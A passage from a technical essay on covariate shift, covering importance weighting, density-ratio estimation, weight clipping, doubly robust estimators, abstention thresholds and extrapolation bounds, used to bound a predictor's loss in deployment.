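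The KL and variance criteria often agree, though. A standard method for such problems moves the centre of the sampling distribution to the most likely way for the event to happen. Li and colleagues prove that, as the noise variance $v$ shrinks, both criteria require a sample size that grows like $v^{-1/2}$. When the boundary of the event is flat, the KL criterion requires $2/e$, or 74%, of the sample needed for a relative standard error of 1. When the boundary curves toward the origin, the variance can become infinite while KL remains finite. However, a finite variance guarantees an error that falls like $n^{-1/2}$, whereas the first term of the KL bound falls only like $n^{-1/4}$.

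### A sample with no rare queries

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 training queries of the three types. On average, one will be rare, but the probability of getting none is $0.9999^{10000}$, or about 37%. The table shows the estimates they would get for the example predictor, whose true deployment average is 0.104. It assumes that the other two types appear in their expected proportions.

| Rare queries in sample | Probability | Estimate $\hat R$ | Standard error calculated from sample | Mean weight | Effective sample size calculated from sample |
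|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.90 | 490 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.104 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 86 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.204 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 56 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.304 | 0.17 | 1.20 | 46 |

When the sample contains no rare query, the estimate leaves out a tenth of deployment and is 26 times too low. But the calculated standard error is 250 times smaller than with one rare query, and the effective sample size rises from 86 to 490. Both look better because the problem would only show up in them if the sample had a rare query. Unbiasedness doesn't help with a single sample, since the high estimates from samples with two or more rare queries offset the low ones only on average.

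If rare queries were a hundred times rarer in training but still made up a tenth of deployment queries, about 99% of samples would contain none. The effective sample size estimated from the sample would still be about 490, although $n/(1+\chi^2)$ would be about 1.

The mean weight is more revealing. Its expected value is 1, and each query type contributes its share of deployment queries to that value, so a sample without rare queries has a mean weight of about 0.90. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends checking the mean weight alongside the effective sample size and the confidence interval. The check isn't conclusive, because the number of specialized queries also varies and gives the mean weight a standard deviation of 0.04. A cutoff at 0.95 would misclassify about one in ten samples with no rare query and about one in ten with exactly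 one. Developers who self-normalize should look at the mean weight before dividing by it. Those who know the ratio only up to a constant can't use this check.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the variance calculated from the sample is unreliable in general. For any tolerance, they find a sample size by which this variance will probably have fallen below the tolerance, whatever the two distributions are, but the sample size that importance sampling needs can be arbitrarily large. The result is mostly conceptual, since their limit on the sample size by which the variance falls below 0.1 is about $10^{303}$. They also give a practical example, equivalent to 100 yes/no features that each become present 70% of the time instead of 50%. In this example, the standard error calculated from the sample stayed fairly small up to a million samples, even when the actual error was large.

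Estimates of $\chi^2$ can fail in the same way. For a Gaussian shift of 3.5 standard deviations, Sanz-Alonso estimated $\chi^2$ by simulation with 100 million samples and reported a necessary sample size of about 10,000. The exact formula for $\chi^2$ gives about 173,000. The samples probably came from the unshifted Gaussian, which would explain the difference. The largest of 100 million such draws is usually about 5.6 standard deviations from the mean, but most of $\chi^2$ comes from values around 7 standard deviations away.

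As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over many samples of size $n$ and requiring that average to be below a threshold such as 1%. In the three-type example the average is about 6%, which correctly gives a warning. But a developer with only one sample, containing no rare query, would find a share of only 0.4%. Chatterjee and Diaconis also construct a case in which one of many equally common training queries makes up half of deployment. Even the average misleads there, because small samples almost never contain that query.

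### Clipping large weights

Developers often limit the influence of large weights by *clipping* them, which means replacing $w$ with $\min(w,\gamma)$ or setting every weight above $\gamma$ to zero. If losses are at most $M$, the variance is then at most $\gamma MR/n$, even when $\chi^2$ is infinite. But clipping makes the estimate too low on average, and more data from the same distribution doesn't reduce this bias.

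Suppose we clip the example predictor's weights by setting all those above 100 to zero. The estimate then has a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.0004. At 10,000 queries, clipping removes a variance of 0.01 and adds a squared bias of 0.01, so the mean squared error stays the same. Clipping would reduce this error with fewer queries and increase it with more. For a safety estimate, though, the added bias is worse than the variance removed, because the clipped estimate nearly always makes the predictor look safer than it is.

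Fortunately, we can bound what clipping leaves out. If $w_\gamma$ is the clipped weight, then

$$0\le R-\mathbb{E}_P[w_\gamma\,\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[(w-w_\gamma)\,\ell]\le M\left(1-\mathbb{E}_P[w_\gamma]\right).$$

The developer can estimate the right-hand side from the mean clipped weight. In the example, that mean is about 0.90 whether or not the sample contains a rare query, so $R$ lies between roughly 0.004 and 0.104, plus an allowance for sampling error. The upper end equals the true value because this predictor gets every rare query completely wrong. If the clipped weight is $\min(w,\gamma)$, the right-hand side is the second term of the truncated bound.

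*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) uses clipped weights in this way to build an inner and an outer confidence interval, which together account for sampling error and for the queries that clipping leaves out. The method remains valid when some deployment queries have zero probability in training. The unclipped estimate would miss those queries no matter how large the sample.

Clipping can also make learning worse. In the experiment with the unit circle, at a ratio of 0.75, Cortes and colleagues saw no change until they clipped the largest 1% of weights, and then the error increased. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from errors in estimating the ratio. They got better results by sorting the weights into groups of similar size and replacing each weight with its group's average. This method ranges from ordinary importance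 weighting, with one query per group, to unweighted learning, with a single group. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation, and the error fell faster than with the original weights.

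## Estimating unknown ratios and reducing them

Developers rarely know the density ratio $w(x)$, but they can estimate it by comparing training queries with queries from deployment, if they have a collection of each. The comparison doesn't require correct answers, so unlabeled queries, which are easy to collect, are enough.

### Two ways to estimate the ratio

One method trains a classifier to guess which collection a query came from. If the collections are equally large, Bayes' theorem says that a query $x$ came from deployment with probability $p(x)=Q(x)/(P(x)+Q(x))$, and so

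$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}.$$

The developer substitutes the classifier's probability for $p(x)$. If the training collection is $k$ times as large as the deployment collection, they multiply the result by $k$.

The classifier has to estimate the probability accurately, not only guess the right collection, because the ratio depends on the probability's exact value. The table shows how much the estimate changes for the three query types when the classifier's probability is too low by 0.001.

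| Query type | True ratio | Correct probability of deployment | Ratio if the probability is 0.001 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.505 | 0.3356 | 0.503 |
| Specialized | 40.4 | 0.9758 | 38.8 |
| Rare | 1000 | 0.9990 | 499 |

The second method fits the ratio directly by least squares. For a candidate function $r$, it minimizes

$$J(r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r].$$

The change-of-measure identity gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,r]$, so $J(r)$ equals $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_P[(r-w)^2]-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$. The last term doesn't depend on $r$, so minimizing $J$ minimizes the mean squared error of $r$ as an estimate of $w$ under $P$, although both averages in $J$ can be estimated without knowing $w$.

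Since the squared error is never negative, the same algebra shows that every candidate $r$ satisfies $2\,\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]\le1+\chi^2$. A developer can therefore use fresh queries to estimate a lower limit on $\chi^2$, and so on the size of the shift. The queries don't give an upper limit, because the candidate may be far too small in a region where the true ratio is enormous.

If $r$ takes a single value for each of the three query types, both methods estimate that value as the type's share of the deployment sample divided by its share of the training sample. When queries have many parts, hardly any appear twice, so the estimate depends on how the method generalizes from similar queries.

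*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, by Enabe and Provasi, compares several methods on bank-marketing records and census data. Two older direct methods, run with default settings, produced almost the same ratio for every record, so the effective sample size was about 97% of the actual one. With a classifier, it was between 9% and 28%. The older methods probably missed most of the shift, so their high effective sample size is not evidence that their estimates were good.

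### How errors in the ratio affect the estimated loss

Suppose the developer weights training losses by an estimate $\hat w$. With unlimited labeled queries, the weighted average converges to $\mathbb{E}_P[\hat w\,\ell]$, which differs from the true deployment average by $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-\hat w)\,\ell]$. Enabe and Provasi bound this difference in two ways:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[(w-\hat w)\,\ell]\big|\le M\,\mathbb{E}_P|w-\hat w|,\qquad \big|\mathbb{E}_P[(w-\hat w)\,\ell]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(w-\hat w)^2]\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^2]}.$$

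We get the first bound, the L1 bound, by replacing every loss with the ceiling, and the second, the L2 bound, from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $\hat w$ averages 1 over training queries, as the true ratio does, we can halve the L1 bound in the same way as the total variation bound.

Suppose a developer estimates the ratio of rare queries as 500 instead of 1000 and gets the other two right. With $M=1$, the L1 bound is 0.05. For the earlier predictor, which gets every rare query wrong, the L2 bound is also about 0.05. This matches the actual error, since the estimated deployment loss is 0.054 instead of 0.104. For a predictor with a loss of 0.001 on every query, the L2 bound is 0.005.

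More labeled queries don't reduce this error, and the developer can't calculate either bound without knowing $w$. Enabe and Provasi therefore began with a case where they knew it. They drew 10,000 numbers from each of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and fitted a small neural network by least squares to estimate the ratio. When the means were 0.5 apart, the learned weights closely reproduced the deployment mean and mean square, but the root mean squared error of the ratio was 0.127, above their target of 0.05. Requiring the weights to average 1 and to match those two deployment averages reduced that error to 0.080.

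Matching a few averages is weak evidence that the ratio is right everywhere, but it guarantees the right average for any loss that is a linear combination of the matched quantities. For other losses, the error comes only from the part that no such combination can reproduce. Enabe and Provasi's test losses were multiples of the squared input, whose average they had matched. All 100 weighted estimates agreed with the true loss to within their allowance for sampling error.

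For larger shifts, with means 1.5 or 2 standard deviations apart, the network underestimated the largest ratios, so its estimate of $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ was between 26% and 87% too low. For a shift of 2, the learned weights gave an effective sample size of 4.3% of the actual sample size, while the true ratio gives 1.8%.

Enabe and Provasi also used real data to compute upper limits on the deployment error rate that should have held with 95% confidence. In three comparisons between US states, where the share of positive answers hardly changed, the limits held in every run. In the other three, this share changed by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points, and the limits held in 40%, 30% and 0% of runs. They conclude that the covariate shift assumption had failed. They may be right, but the share of positive answers can also change under covariate shift, because the mix of queries changes. They also left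 the error in the ratio out of their limits and capped every weight at 5, so the failures could have had more than one cause.

### Why scarce training queries make estimation hard

A sample of 10,000 deployment queries contains about 1,000 rare ones, which is enough to estimate their deployment share well. A training sample of the same size contains one on average. The estimated ratio is infinite if the training sample contains no rare queries, 1000 if it contains one, and 500 if it contains two. If a group has training probability $p$, the relative error of its estimated ratio is roughly $1/\sqrt{np}$ for $n$ training queries. Reducing this error to 10% for the rare queries would take a million training queries.

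Some of this error cancels if the developer estimates both the ratio and the loss from the same training sample. If the sample contains two rare queries, each gets a weight of about 500, and together they make up a tenth of the total weight, which is the correct share. With estimated ratios, the example predictor's estimated loss is about 0.104 whether the sample contains one, two or three rare queries, whereas the exact ratios gave 0.104, 0.204 and 0.304. If the sample contains none, the estimate is still only 0.004. The cancellation also requires a few large groups. A flexible model of the ratio can overfit the queries used to train it, so many theorems require separate samples for estimating the ratio and the loss.

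Liu and colleagues study ratios with no upper limit. Classifiers can produce such ratios, but the theory for them typically assumes that the true ratio has a simple parametric form. Liu and colleagues instead compare $Q$ with a mixture of both distributions, $(1-\alpha)P+\alpha Q$. The resulting *relative density ratio* is

$$\phi(x)=\frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x)+1-\alpha},$$

which never exceeds $1/\alpha$. They estimate $\phi$, cap the estimate slightly below $1/\alpha$ and convert it back to a value of $w$. The conversion brings the original difficulty back. With $\alpha=1/2$, ratios of 500 and 1000 correspond to $\phi=1.996$ and $\phi=1.998$, so a tiny error in $\phi$ becomes a huge error in $w$.

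Their guarantee assumes that $\mathbb{E}_P[w^m]$ is finite for some $m>2$ and that $\phi$ is smooth, to a degree measured by a number $\iota\ge1/2$. With $n$ unlabeled queries from each distribution, the root mean squared error of the estimated ratio is then at most of order

$$n^{-\frac{\iota}{2\iota+1}\left(1-\frac4m\right)}.$$

This bound shrinks with $n$ only if $m$ exceeds 4. Even if every moment is finite, the rate at $\iota=1/2$ is no better than about $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many queries.

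Liu and colleagues then use the weights for regression. Their theory requires about $n^{1+1/(2\iota)}$ unlabeled queries for $n$ labeled ones if the regression is to learn at nearly the best possible rate over the whole range of smoothness they consider. For $\iota=1/2$ and 10,000 labeled queries, that is 100 million unlabeled queries, ignoring constants. They point out that unlabeled text is abundant on the web. But half of the unlabeled queries have to come from deployment, and a developer may have none of those before release.

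### Adding a model of the loss

Weighting can be combined with a second model, $g(x)$, that predicts the loss on each query. The estimate of the deployment loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[g]+\mathbb{E}_P[\hat w\,(\ell-g)].$$

The first term averages the predicted loss over unlabeled deployment queries, and the second uses labeled training queries to correct it. Subtracting the estimate from the true deployment average leaves $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-\hat w)(\ell-g)]$. This is zero if either the ratio or the loss model is exactly right, so statisticians call such methods *doubly robust*. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error is at most the product of the root mean squared errors of $\hat w$ and $g$. If each falls like $n^{-1/4}$, the product falls like $n^{-1/2}$.

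Lee and Ma analyze a version for training a predictor $f$ with squared loss. It starts with a pilot model $f_0$ of the mean answer and chooses $f$ to minimize

$$\frac1{n_P}\sum_{i}\hat w(x_i)\Big[(y_i-f(x_i))^2-(f_0(x_i)-f(x_i))^2\Big]+\frac1{n_Q}\sum_{j}(f_0(x'_j)-f(x'_j))^2,$$

where the $x_i$ are training queries with answers $y_i$, and the $x'_j$ are deployment queries without answers. The second sum treats the pilot's predictions as answers, and the first corrects for the pilot's mistakes. Lee and Ma prove that, with high probability, the excess deployment loss is at most four times the product of the root mean squared errors of $\hat w$ and $f_0$, plus terms that reflect the sample sizes and the flexibility of the model class. For neural networks with limited weights, these extra terms fall like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the correct function, that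 answers and predictions lie between $-1$ and $1$, and that $\hat w$ and $f_0$ are bounded.

The product is small only if the two models don't both have large errors on the same queries, and scarce training data tends to make both models worse at once. Suppose the labeled sample contains no rare queries, the estimated ratio for them is zero, and the loss model predicts that the example predictor has zero loss on them. The root mean squared errors are then 10 for the ratio and 0.01 for the loss. Their product is 0.1, which equals the loss that the estimate misses.

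Lee and Ma also state informally that, for well-specified models with finitely many parameters, the excess loss falls like $1/n$ no matter how inaccurate $\hat w$ and $f_0$ are. This must require a further condition, because if $\hat w$ is zero everywhere, the training answers drop out of the formula and minimizing what remains reproduces the pilot's errors.

### Computing the ratio on a representation

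A long query contains many details that don't affect its answer. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) first use labeled training data to learn a short numerical summary $R(x)$ of each input, called a *representation*. They then train a classifier on the representations to estimate the density ratio, and finally fit a weighted predictor that takes only the representation as input.

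This is valid if the representation keeps everything in the query that helps to predict the answer. Inputs with the same representation then have the same answer distribution and receive the same prediction, so they have the same expected loss, and only the frequency of each representation matters. The ratio for a representation $u$ is

$$w_R(u)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\mid R(x)=u\big],$$

the average full ratio over the training queries that share it. Averaging can hide very large ratios. For any predictor, including one that sees the whole query, using $w_R$ in place of $w$ changes the estimated deployment loss by

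$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[w_R\,\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{Cov}_P(w,\ell\mid R)\big].$$

The estimate is therefore too low when the predictor does worse on the higher-ratio queries among those with the same representation. Suppose the representation records only a broad topic that covers both specialized and rare queries. Together they make up 1% of training and 50% of deployment, so they share a ratio of 50, and the ratio of 1000 can't be recovered from the representation. The example predictor's estimated loss is then 0.010, about a tenth of its true loss of 0.104.

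If the predictor also sees only the topic, covariate shift can fail for representations even though the probability of each answer given the full query stays the same. Suppose the correct probability of "yes" is 0.9 for specialized queries and 0.1 for rare ones. If rare queries make up 1% of the topic in training and 20% in deployment, the probability of "yes" given the topic drops from 0.892 to 0.74. Jiao and colleagues show that the resulting error in the estimated log loss is at most the average size of this change over deployment, multiplied by the largest log-odds the predictor can output.

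This barely affects the training loss. Always predicting 0.892 for the topic adds only 0.0002 nats to the average training loss, but 0.17 nats to the average deployment loss. A representation learned from training answers could easily discard the detail that separates the two kinds of query.

When the representation does keep everything relevant, the gain can be large. Jiao and colleagues analyze inputs with many independent coordinates, only one of which affects the answer. Under weighting by the full ratio, each irrelevant coordinate with a shift of strength $\tau$, between $-1$ and $1$, multiplies the leading term of the excess loss by $1+\tau^2/3$. Twenty such coordinates with $\tau=0.5$ make it about five times as large. Weights computed on the relevant coordinate alone avoid this increase. The main theorems assume that the learned representation keeps everything relevant and that the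 full ratio lies between two positive constants, so they don't cover unbounded ratios.

In experiments on six datasets, weighting by representation had the highest average accuracy of the four variants that Jiao and colleagues compared. It did much worse with networks already trained on a large image collection. On three of four tests with photographs from different sources, it was less accurate than training without adaptation, in one case 85.9% against 95.8%.

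### Training with weights

Developers can also use the estimated ratios during training, by minimizing the weighted loss. As Shimodaira found, this helps a misspecified model, because the weights determine which errors it makes. In the earlier example where deployment consists only of query $b$, weighted training moves the constant prediction from 0.5 to 0.1, which is correct for $b$.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extends this point from simple parametric models to kernel ridge regression, which can fit very flexible functions. As the training sample grows, the fitted function approaches the best approximation in the model class. The weights determine which queries it is best for, and without weights these are the training queries. If the class contains the correct function, the fit approaches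 that function with or without weights, so weighting gains nothing in the limit and usually adds variance.

When a neural network is flexible enough to fit every training answer, the loss on each training query can get close to zero, and multiplying it by 2 or by 50 then makes little difference. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that weighting classes differently affected deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. In 2021 Xu and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation, and also proved a bound that suggests weighting can still help a network generalize.

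More recent experiments with networks have given mixed results. Enabe and Provasi trained income classifiers on census data from one US state and tested them on another. Weighting reduced the error rate in four of five pairs, by between 1.4% and 5.9% of its unweighted value, but in the fifth, Florida and Alaska, it raised the error rate by a similar amount. In experiments by Jiao and colleagues, adding full-ratio weights to a predictor with learned features improved accuracy on three datasets, left it unchanged on two and lowered it on one. Evidently, weights can matter for networks, at least when training errors don't all vanish. If answers are truly uncertain, a predictor that gives good probabilities has a positive log loss on its training queries, so the argument about vanishing losses doesn't apply to it.

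### Adding deployment queries to training

Weighting leaves the training distribution unchanged, but a developer who can change that distribution can lower the ratio itself. Suppose a share $a$ of training queries comes from $Q$ and the rest from $P$. Then, as with the subpopulations considered earlier, no query is more than $1/a$ times as common in deployment as in training. Liu and colleagues use the same limit to keep their relative ratio bounded. With $a=5\%$, the ratio is at most 20, so an average excess loss of 0.001 on the new mixture guarantees an average of at most 0.02 in deployment.

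For the three query types at $\varepsilon=0.001$, the exact worst case is 0.136 without mixing, 0.091 with $a=1\%$, 0.020 with $a=5\%$ and 0.005 with $a=20\%$.

$\varepsilon$ must refer to the new mixture. The example predictor has an average loss of 0.0002 on the old training distribution but 0.0054 on the mixture with $a=5\%$. Multiplying the latter by 20 gives 0.108, just above the predictor's true deployment loss. Mixing therefore improves the guarantee only if further training lowers the loss on the added queries.

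The main difficulty is obtaining correct answers to deployment queries, which may require experts or months of waiting. The sample also has to represent $Q$. If a developer collects 500 deployment queries and repeats them until they make up 5% of training, the factor of 20 applies to those 500 queries and not to others like them. If deployment moves to a new distribution, the limit becomes $1/a$ times the largest density ratio of the new deployment distribution to the old one, which may be infinite.

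### Refusing queries with high ratios

A predictor can also abstain whenever $w(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The answered queries then contribute

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell\,\mathbf 1\{w\le\tau\}\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w\,\ell\,\mathbf 1\{w\le\tau\}\big]\le\tau\varepsilon$$

to the deployment average, where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{w\le\tau\}$ is 1 for answered queries and 0 for refused ones. No loss ceiling is necessary. To get the average loss per answered query, we divide by the share of deployment queries that the predictor answers.

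In the example at $\varepsilon=0.001$, a predictor with a threshold of 50 refuses the rare queries. The answered queries contribute at most 0.05 to the error, or 0.056 per answered query. A threshold of 10 lowers this bound to 0.01, but the predictor then refuses half of all deployment queries. Tests on training queries would understate this refusal rate, because only 1% of them have a ratio above 10.

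If each refusal counts as a loss of $c$, the total loss is at most $\tau\varepsilon+c\,Q(w>\tau)$. This is the bound from the strong converse lemma with $c$ in place of the ceiling $M$. Abstaining is worthwhile when a refusal does less harm than the worst answer. That is plausible for a question about drug interactions if the user can ask a pharmacist, but less plausible in an emergency.

The guarantee fails if the developer underestimates the ratio. If the true ratio is never more than $k$ times the estimate, the answered queries contribute at most $k\tau\varepsilon$. Without such a limit, the predictor may answer some queries whose true ratio is far above $\tau$, and each of them can have the maximum loss. The network in the Gaussian test underestimated the largest ratios in this way. Queries unlike anything in either collection are especially risky, because their estimated ratios are extrapolations.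 Users can also undermine the rule by rephrasing a refused question until they get an answer, which makes the answered wordings more common in deployment than the developer assumed.

### Sampling repeatedly from live traffic

When the deployment distribution keeps changing, the developer can regularly sample recent queries, obtain their answers and retrain. Let $Q_t$ be the deployment distribution in month $t$. For a predictor trained on the previous month's queries, the density ratio is $Q_t(x)/Q_{t-1}(x)$. If no query more than doubles in frequency in a month, the deployment loss is at most $2\varepsilon$. The bound rises to $8\varepsilon$ with a lag of three months and $1{,}024\varepsilon$ with a lag of ten.

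That calculation fails when a new kind of query appears. The developer then has to use the total variation bound instead, computed from the share of probability that moves between updates.

Live sampling has an advantage over a fixed training set because a kind of query too rare to appear in the sample is also rare in use. If a kind is missing from 10,000 recent queries, it probably makes up less than 0.03% of traffic. But many such kinds can add up to a substantial share.

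The developer has to keep paying for correct answers and for retraining, and $\varepsilon$ must be established again for each new version. Some answers also take time to arrive. Nobody knows whether a patient will return to hospital within a month until the month is over, so the lag for that question is at least a month. During a sudden event, such as an epidemic, the mix of questions may change completely before the next update. The predictor can also change which queries it receives. If a new version handles legal questions well, people may start to ask it harder ones, which won't be among the queries collected from users of the old version.

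## Bounds that use the structure of the predictor's errors

The density-ratio bounds allow for a predictor that is right on nearly every training query and completely wrong on a few that are common in deployment. Many predictors can't fail like this because their errors on different queries are linked. For example, if a model predicts rent as a fixed price per square metre and that price is too high, every prediction is too high, so the training loss on ordinary flats limits how wrong the model can be about large ones. In such cases, we can often replace the largest density ratio $C$ with a smaller number, which may be finite even if deployment queries never occur in training.

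### The largest ratio of average losses

Let $\mathcal L$ be the set of excess-loss functions that the predictor could have, given its model class and our assumptions about the correct answers. Define

$$A=\sup_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]}{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]},$$

leaving out functions for which both averages are zero. Then $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le A\varepsilon$ for every predictor in the class, and no smaller constant works for all of them. Every non-negative loss satisfies $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le C\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]$, so $A$ is never larger than $C$. If $\mathcal L$ contains every non-negative function, $A=C$, because all the loss can fall on queries whose ratio is close to $C$.

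In the example with three query types, suppose the predictor handles specialized and rare queries by the same rule and has the same excess loss on both. Together, these queries have a density ratio of 50, so $A=50$, although $C=1000$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the deployment average is at most 0.05, compared with 0.136 for unrestricted errors.

In *Help Me Help You*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024) define a finer quantity, the *weak modulus of transfer*, which is the largest deployment excess of any predictor in the class whose training excess is at most $\varepsilon$. They measure excess against the best predictor in the class, which makes no difference if the model is well specified. Many standard measures of shift give only upper bounds on this modulus.

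### Linear errors

Suppose a query is a number $x$, its correct mean answer is $\theta x$, and the predictor outputs $\hat\theta x$. Under squared loss, the excess loss is $(\hat\theta-\theta)^2x^2$. If the training inputs are $1$ and $-1$, the average excess loss in training is $(\hat\theta-\theta)^2$. If every deployment input is $3$, the average in deployment is $9(\hat\theta-\theta)^2$. The average excess loss grows ninefold, although the density ratio is infinite.

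With several input features, let $e$ be the vector of coefficient errors and let $\Sigma_P=\mathbb{E}_P[xx^\top]$ and $\Sigma_Q=\mathbb{E}_Q[xx^\top]$ be the matrices of second moments. The two averages are $e^\top\Sigma_Pe$ and $e^\top\Sigma_Qe$. If $\Sigma_P$ is invertible, we can substitute $u=\Sigma_P^{1/2}e$, which gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]}{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}=\frac{u^\top\,\Sigma_P^{-1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{-1/2}\,u}{u^\top u}.$$

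The largest possible value is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in the middle, and it occurs when $u$ is the corresponding eigenvector.

This factor can still be very large, so directions that rarely appear in training cause the same problem as rare queries. If a feature has a second moment of 0.0001 in training and 1 in deployment, the factor is at least 10,000. An average training loss of 0.001 then allows an average deployment loss of 10, and guaranteeing an average deployment loss of 0.01 would require $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

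Such a direction may be hard to spot because it can be a combination of common features. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both training and deployment, but their correlation is 0.9999 in training and 0 in deployment. Their difference, divided by $\sqrt2$, has a second moment of 0.0001 in training and 1 in deployment. The factor is again 10,000, although neither feature's mean or variance has changed.

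Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, derive the same eigenvalue for any model that is a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as a polynomial. They point out that real errors may not lie in the worst direction. As an alternative, they rescale the directions so that each has a second moment of 1 in training, and treat the direction of the error as random. If one of 100 directions has a growth factor of 10,000 and the others have a factor of 1, the average growth factor is about 101, and it is below about 380 in 95% of cases.

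This assumption suits errors caused by noise in ordinary least squares, but other training methods can leave more of the error in the worst direction. Suppose gradient descent halves the coefficient error at each step in a direction with a second moment of 1. In a direction with a second moment of 0.0001, it removes only about 5% of the error in 1,000 steps. If training stops there, almost all the remaining coefficient error is in the second direction.

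Hay and Sharon also show how to use a second model to correct the predictor. Suppose we know that a physical model has a root mean squared error of at most $\delta$ in deployment. If the predictor differs from the physical model by more than $\delta$ there, we can replace it with the closest function in the class that is within $\delta$ of the physical model. This never increases the deployment error and requires no new answers.

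These formulas are for squared loss. Log loss can behave differently when the model is linear in the log-odds. Suppose the correct log-odds of "yes" are $x$, the predictor outputs $x/2$, and training inputs are $\pm10$. The training excess is 0.006 nats, because the correct and predicted probabilities are both close to 0 or both close to 1. At a deployment input of 2 the excess is 0.067 nats, about ten times as large, even though that input is closer to zero than any training input.

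### A small nonlinear term

In the example with training inputs $\pm1$, suppose the slope is wrong by 0.01. The training average is 0.0001, and the linear calculation gives a bound of 0.0009 on the deployment average. Now suppose the predictor's error also includes the term $0.05(x^2-1)$, which is zero at both training inputs and so doesn't change $\varepsilon$. At $x=3$ the term is 0.4, and the deployment loss is $(0.03+0.4)^2\approx0.185$, about 200 times the bound from the linear calculation.

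It makes no difference whether the extra term comes from the predictor or from the correct answers. A linear predictor therefore isn't enough for the guarantee, since the correct function must be linear too, at least approximately. If the nonlinear part of the error has a root mean square of at most $a$ in training and $b$ in deployment, and $\lambda$ is the linear factor, the triangle inequality gives

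$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]}\le\sqrt{\lambda}\,\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+a\big)+b.$$

More training on the same distribution doesn't reduce $b$, and training data alone can't show how large it is.

One response is to include more functions in the class, but this increases the factor. The table gives the growth in squared loss when training inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the error can be any polynomial of at most the stated degree.

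| Degree of the error | Factor at $x=1.1$ | Factor at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 28 |
| 2 | 13 | 873 |
| 3 | 33 | 28,656 |
| 4 | 78 | 956,025 |

Each further degree multiplies the factor by about 34 at $x=3$, but only by about 2.4 at $x=1.1$ once the degree is large. Allowing a little curvature therefore increases the factor much more when $x$ is far from the training range than when it is near.

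Neural networks with the common ReLU activation have a related limitation. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that they quickly become linear along any direction away from the origin, so they don't extrapolate most nonlinear functions. Suppose such a network fits $x^2$ perfectly on $[-1,1]$ and continues past $x=1$ in a straight line with slope 2. At $x=3$ it predicts 5 instead of 9, a squared error of 16. The paper also proves that these networks can learn a linear function beyond the training range if the training inputs are diverse enough.

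### Additive and very smooth functions

This approach does not require linear errors. Suppose training contains equal numbers of general questions in English, medical questions in English and general questions in French, while deployment contains only medical questions in French. Assume that the correct answer and the prediction are each the sum of a part that depends on the language and a part that depends on the topic. The error on French medical questions is then the error on French general questions plus the error on English medical questions, minus the error on English general questions. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its square is at most three times the sum of the three squared errors, which is $9\varepsilon$. This bound holds even though the density ratio is infinite, as in the linear example. But it is no longer guaranteed if some medical terms mean something different in French, because an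 error specific to that combination does not affect the training error.

*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves a more general result for models that sum arbitrary functions of individual features. These models can extrapolate if the distribution of each feature barely changes and the covariance matrix of the features has no direction of near-zero variance. The paper describes its assumptions as stylized and notes that even two-layer neural networks have no guarantee outside the support of the training distribution without further assumptions about the shift.

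Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, study very smooth functions of many variables, where each successive variable matters less. Training inputs are uniform between $-1$ and $1$ in each variable, and deployment inputs can have any distribution in a larger box. If the function is smooth enough for the size of the box, the largest error in the box falls as a power of the number of training examples. The average deployment loss therefore falls too, even if every deployment input lies outside the training range.

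Unusually, extrapolation can slow convergence less when there are more input variables. With few variables, polynomial errors can shrink exponentially as the training set grows, but keeping this rate outside the training range also amplifies noise exponentially. A stable method must converge much more slowly there. With infinitely many variables, convergence is already slower inside the training range, and extrapolating to a moderately larger box need not slow it further. Adcock and colleagues show that the required smoothness is common in problems from physics and engineering, but no comparable result is known for correct answers to questions in ordinary language.

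### Transfer exponents

A weaker assumption is that similar queries have similar losses. Suppose training queries are spread evenly over a unit square and deployment queries lie on the horizontal line through its middle. The line has zero area, so there is no density ratio. Assume the excess loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

Consider the strip of points within a distance $r$ of the line. It has training probability $2r$, so its average loss is at most $\varepsilon/(2r)$. Its points are on average $r/2$ from the line. Hence

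$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2r}+\frac{Lr}{2},$$

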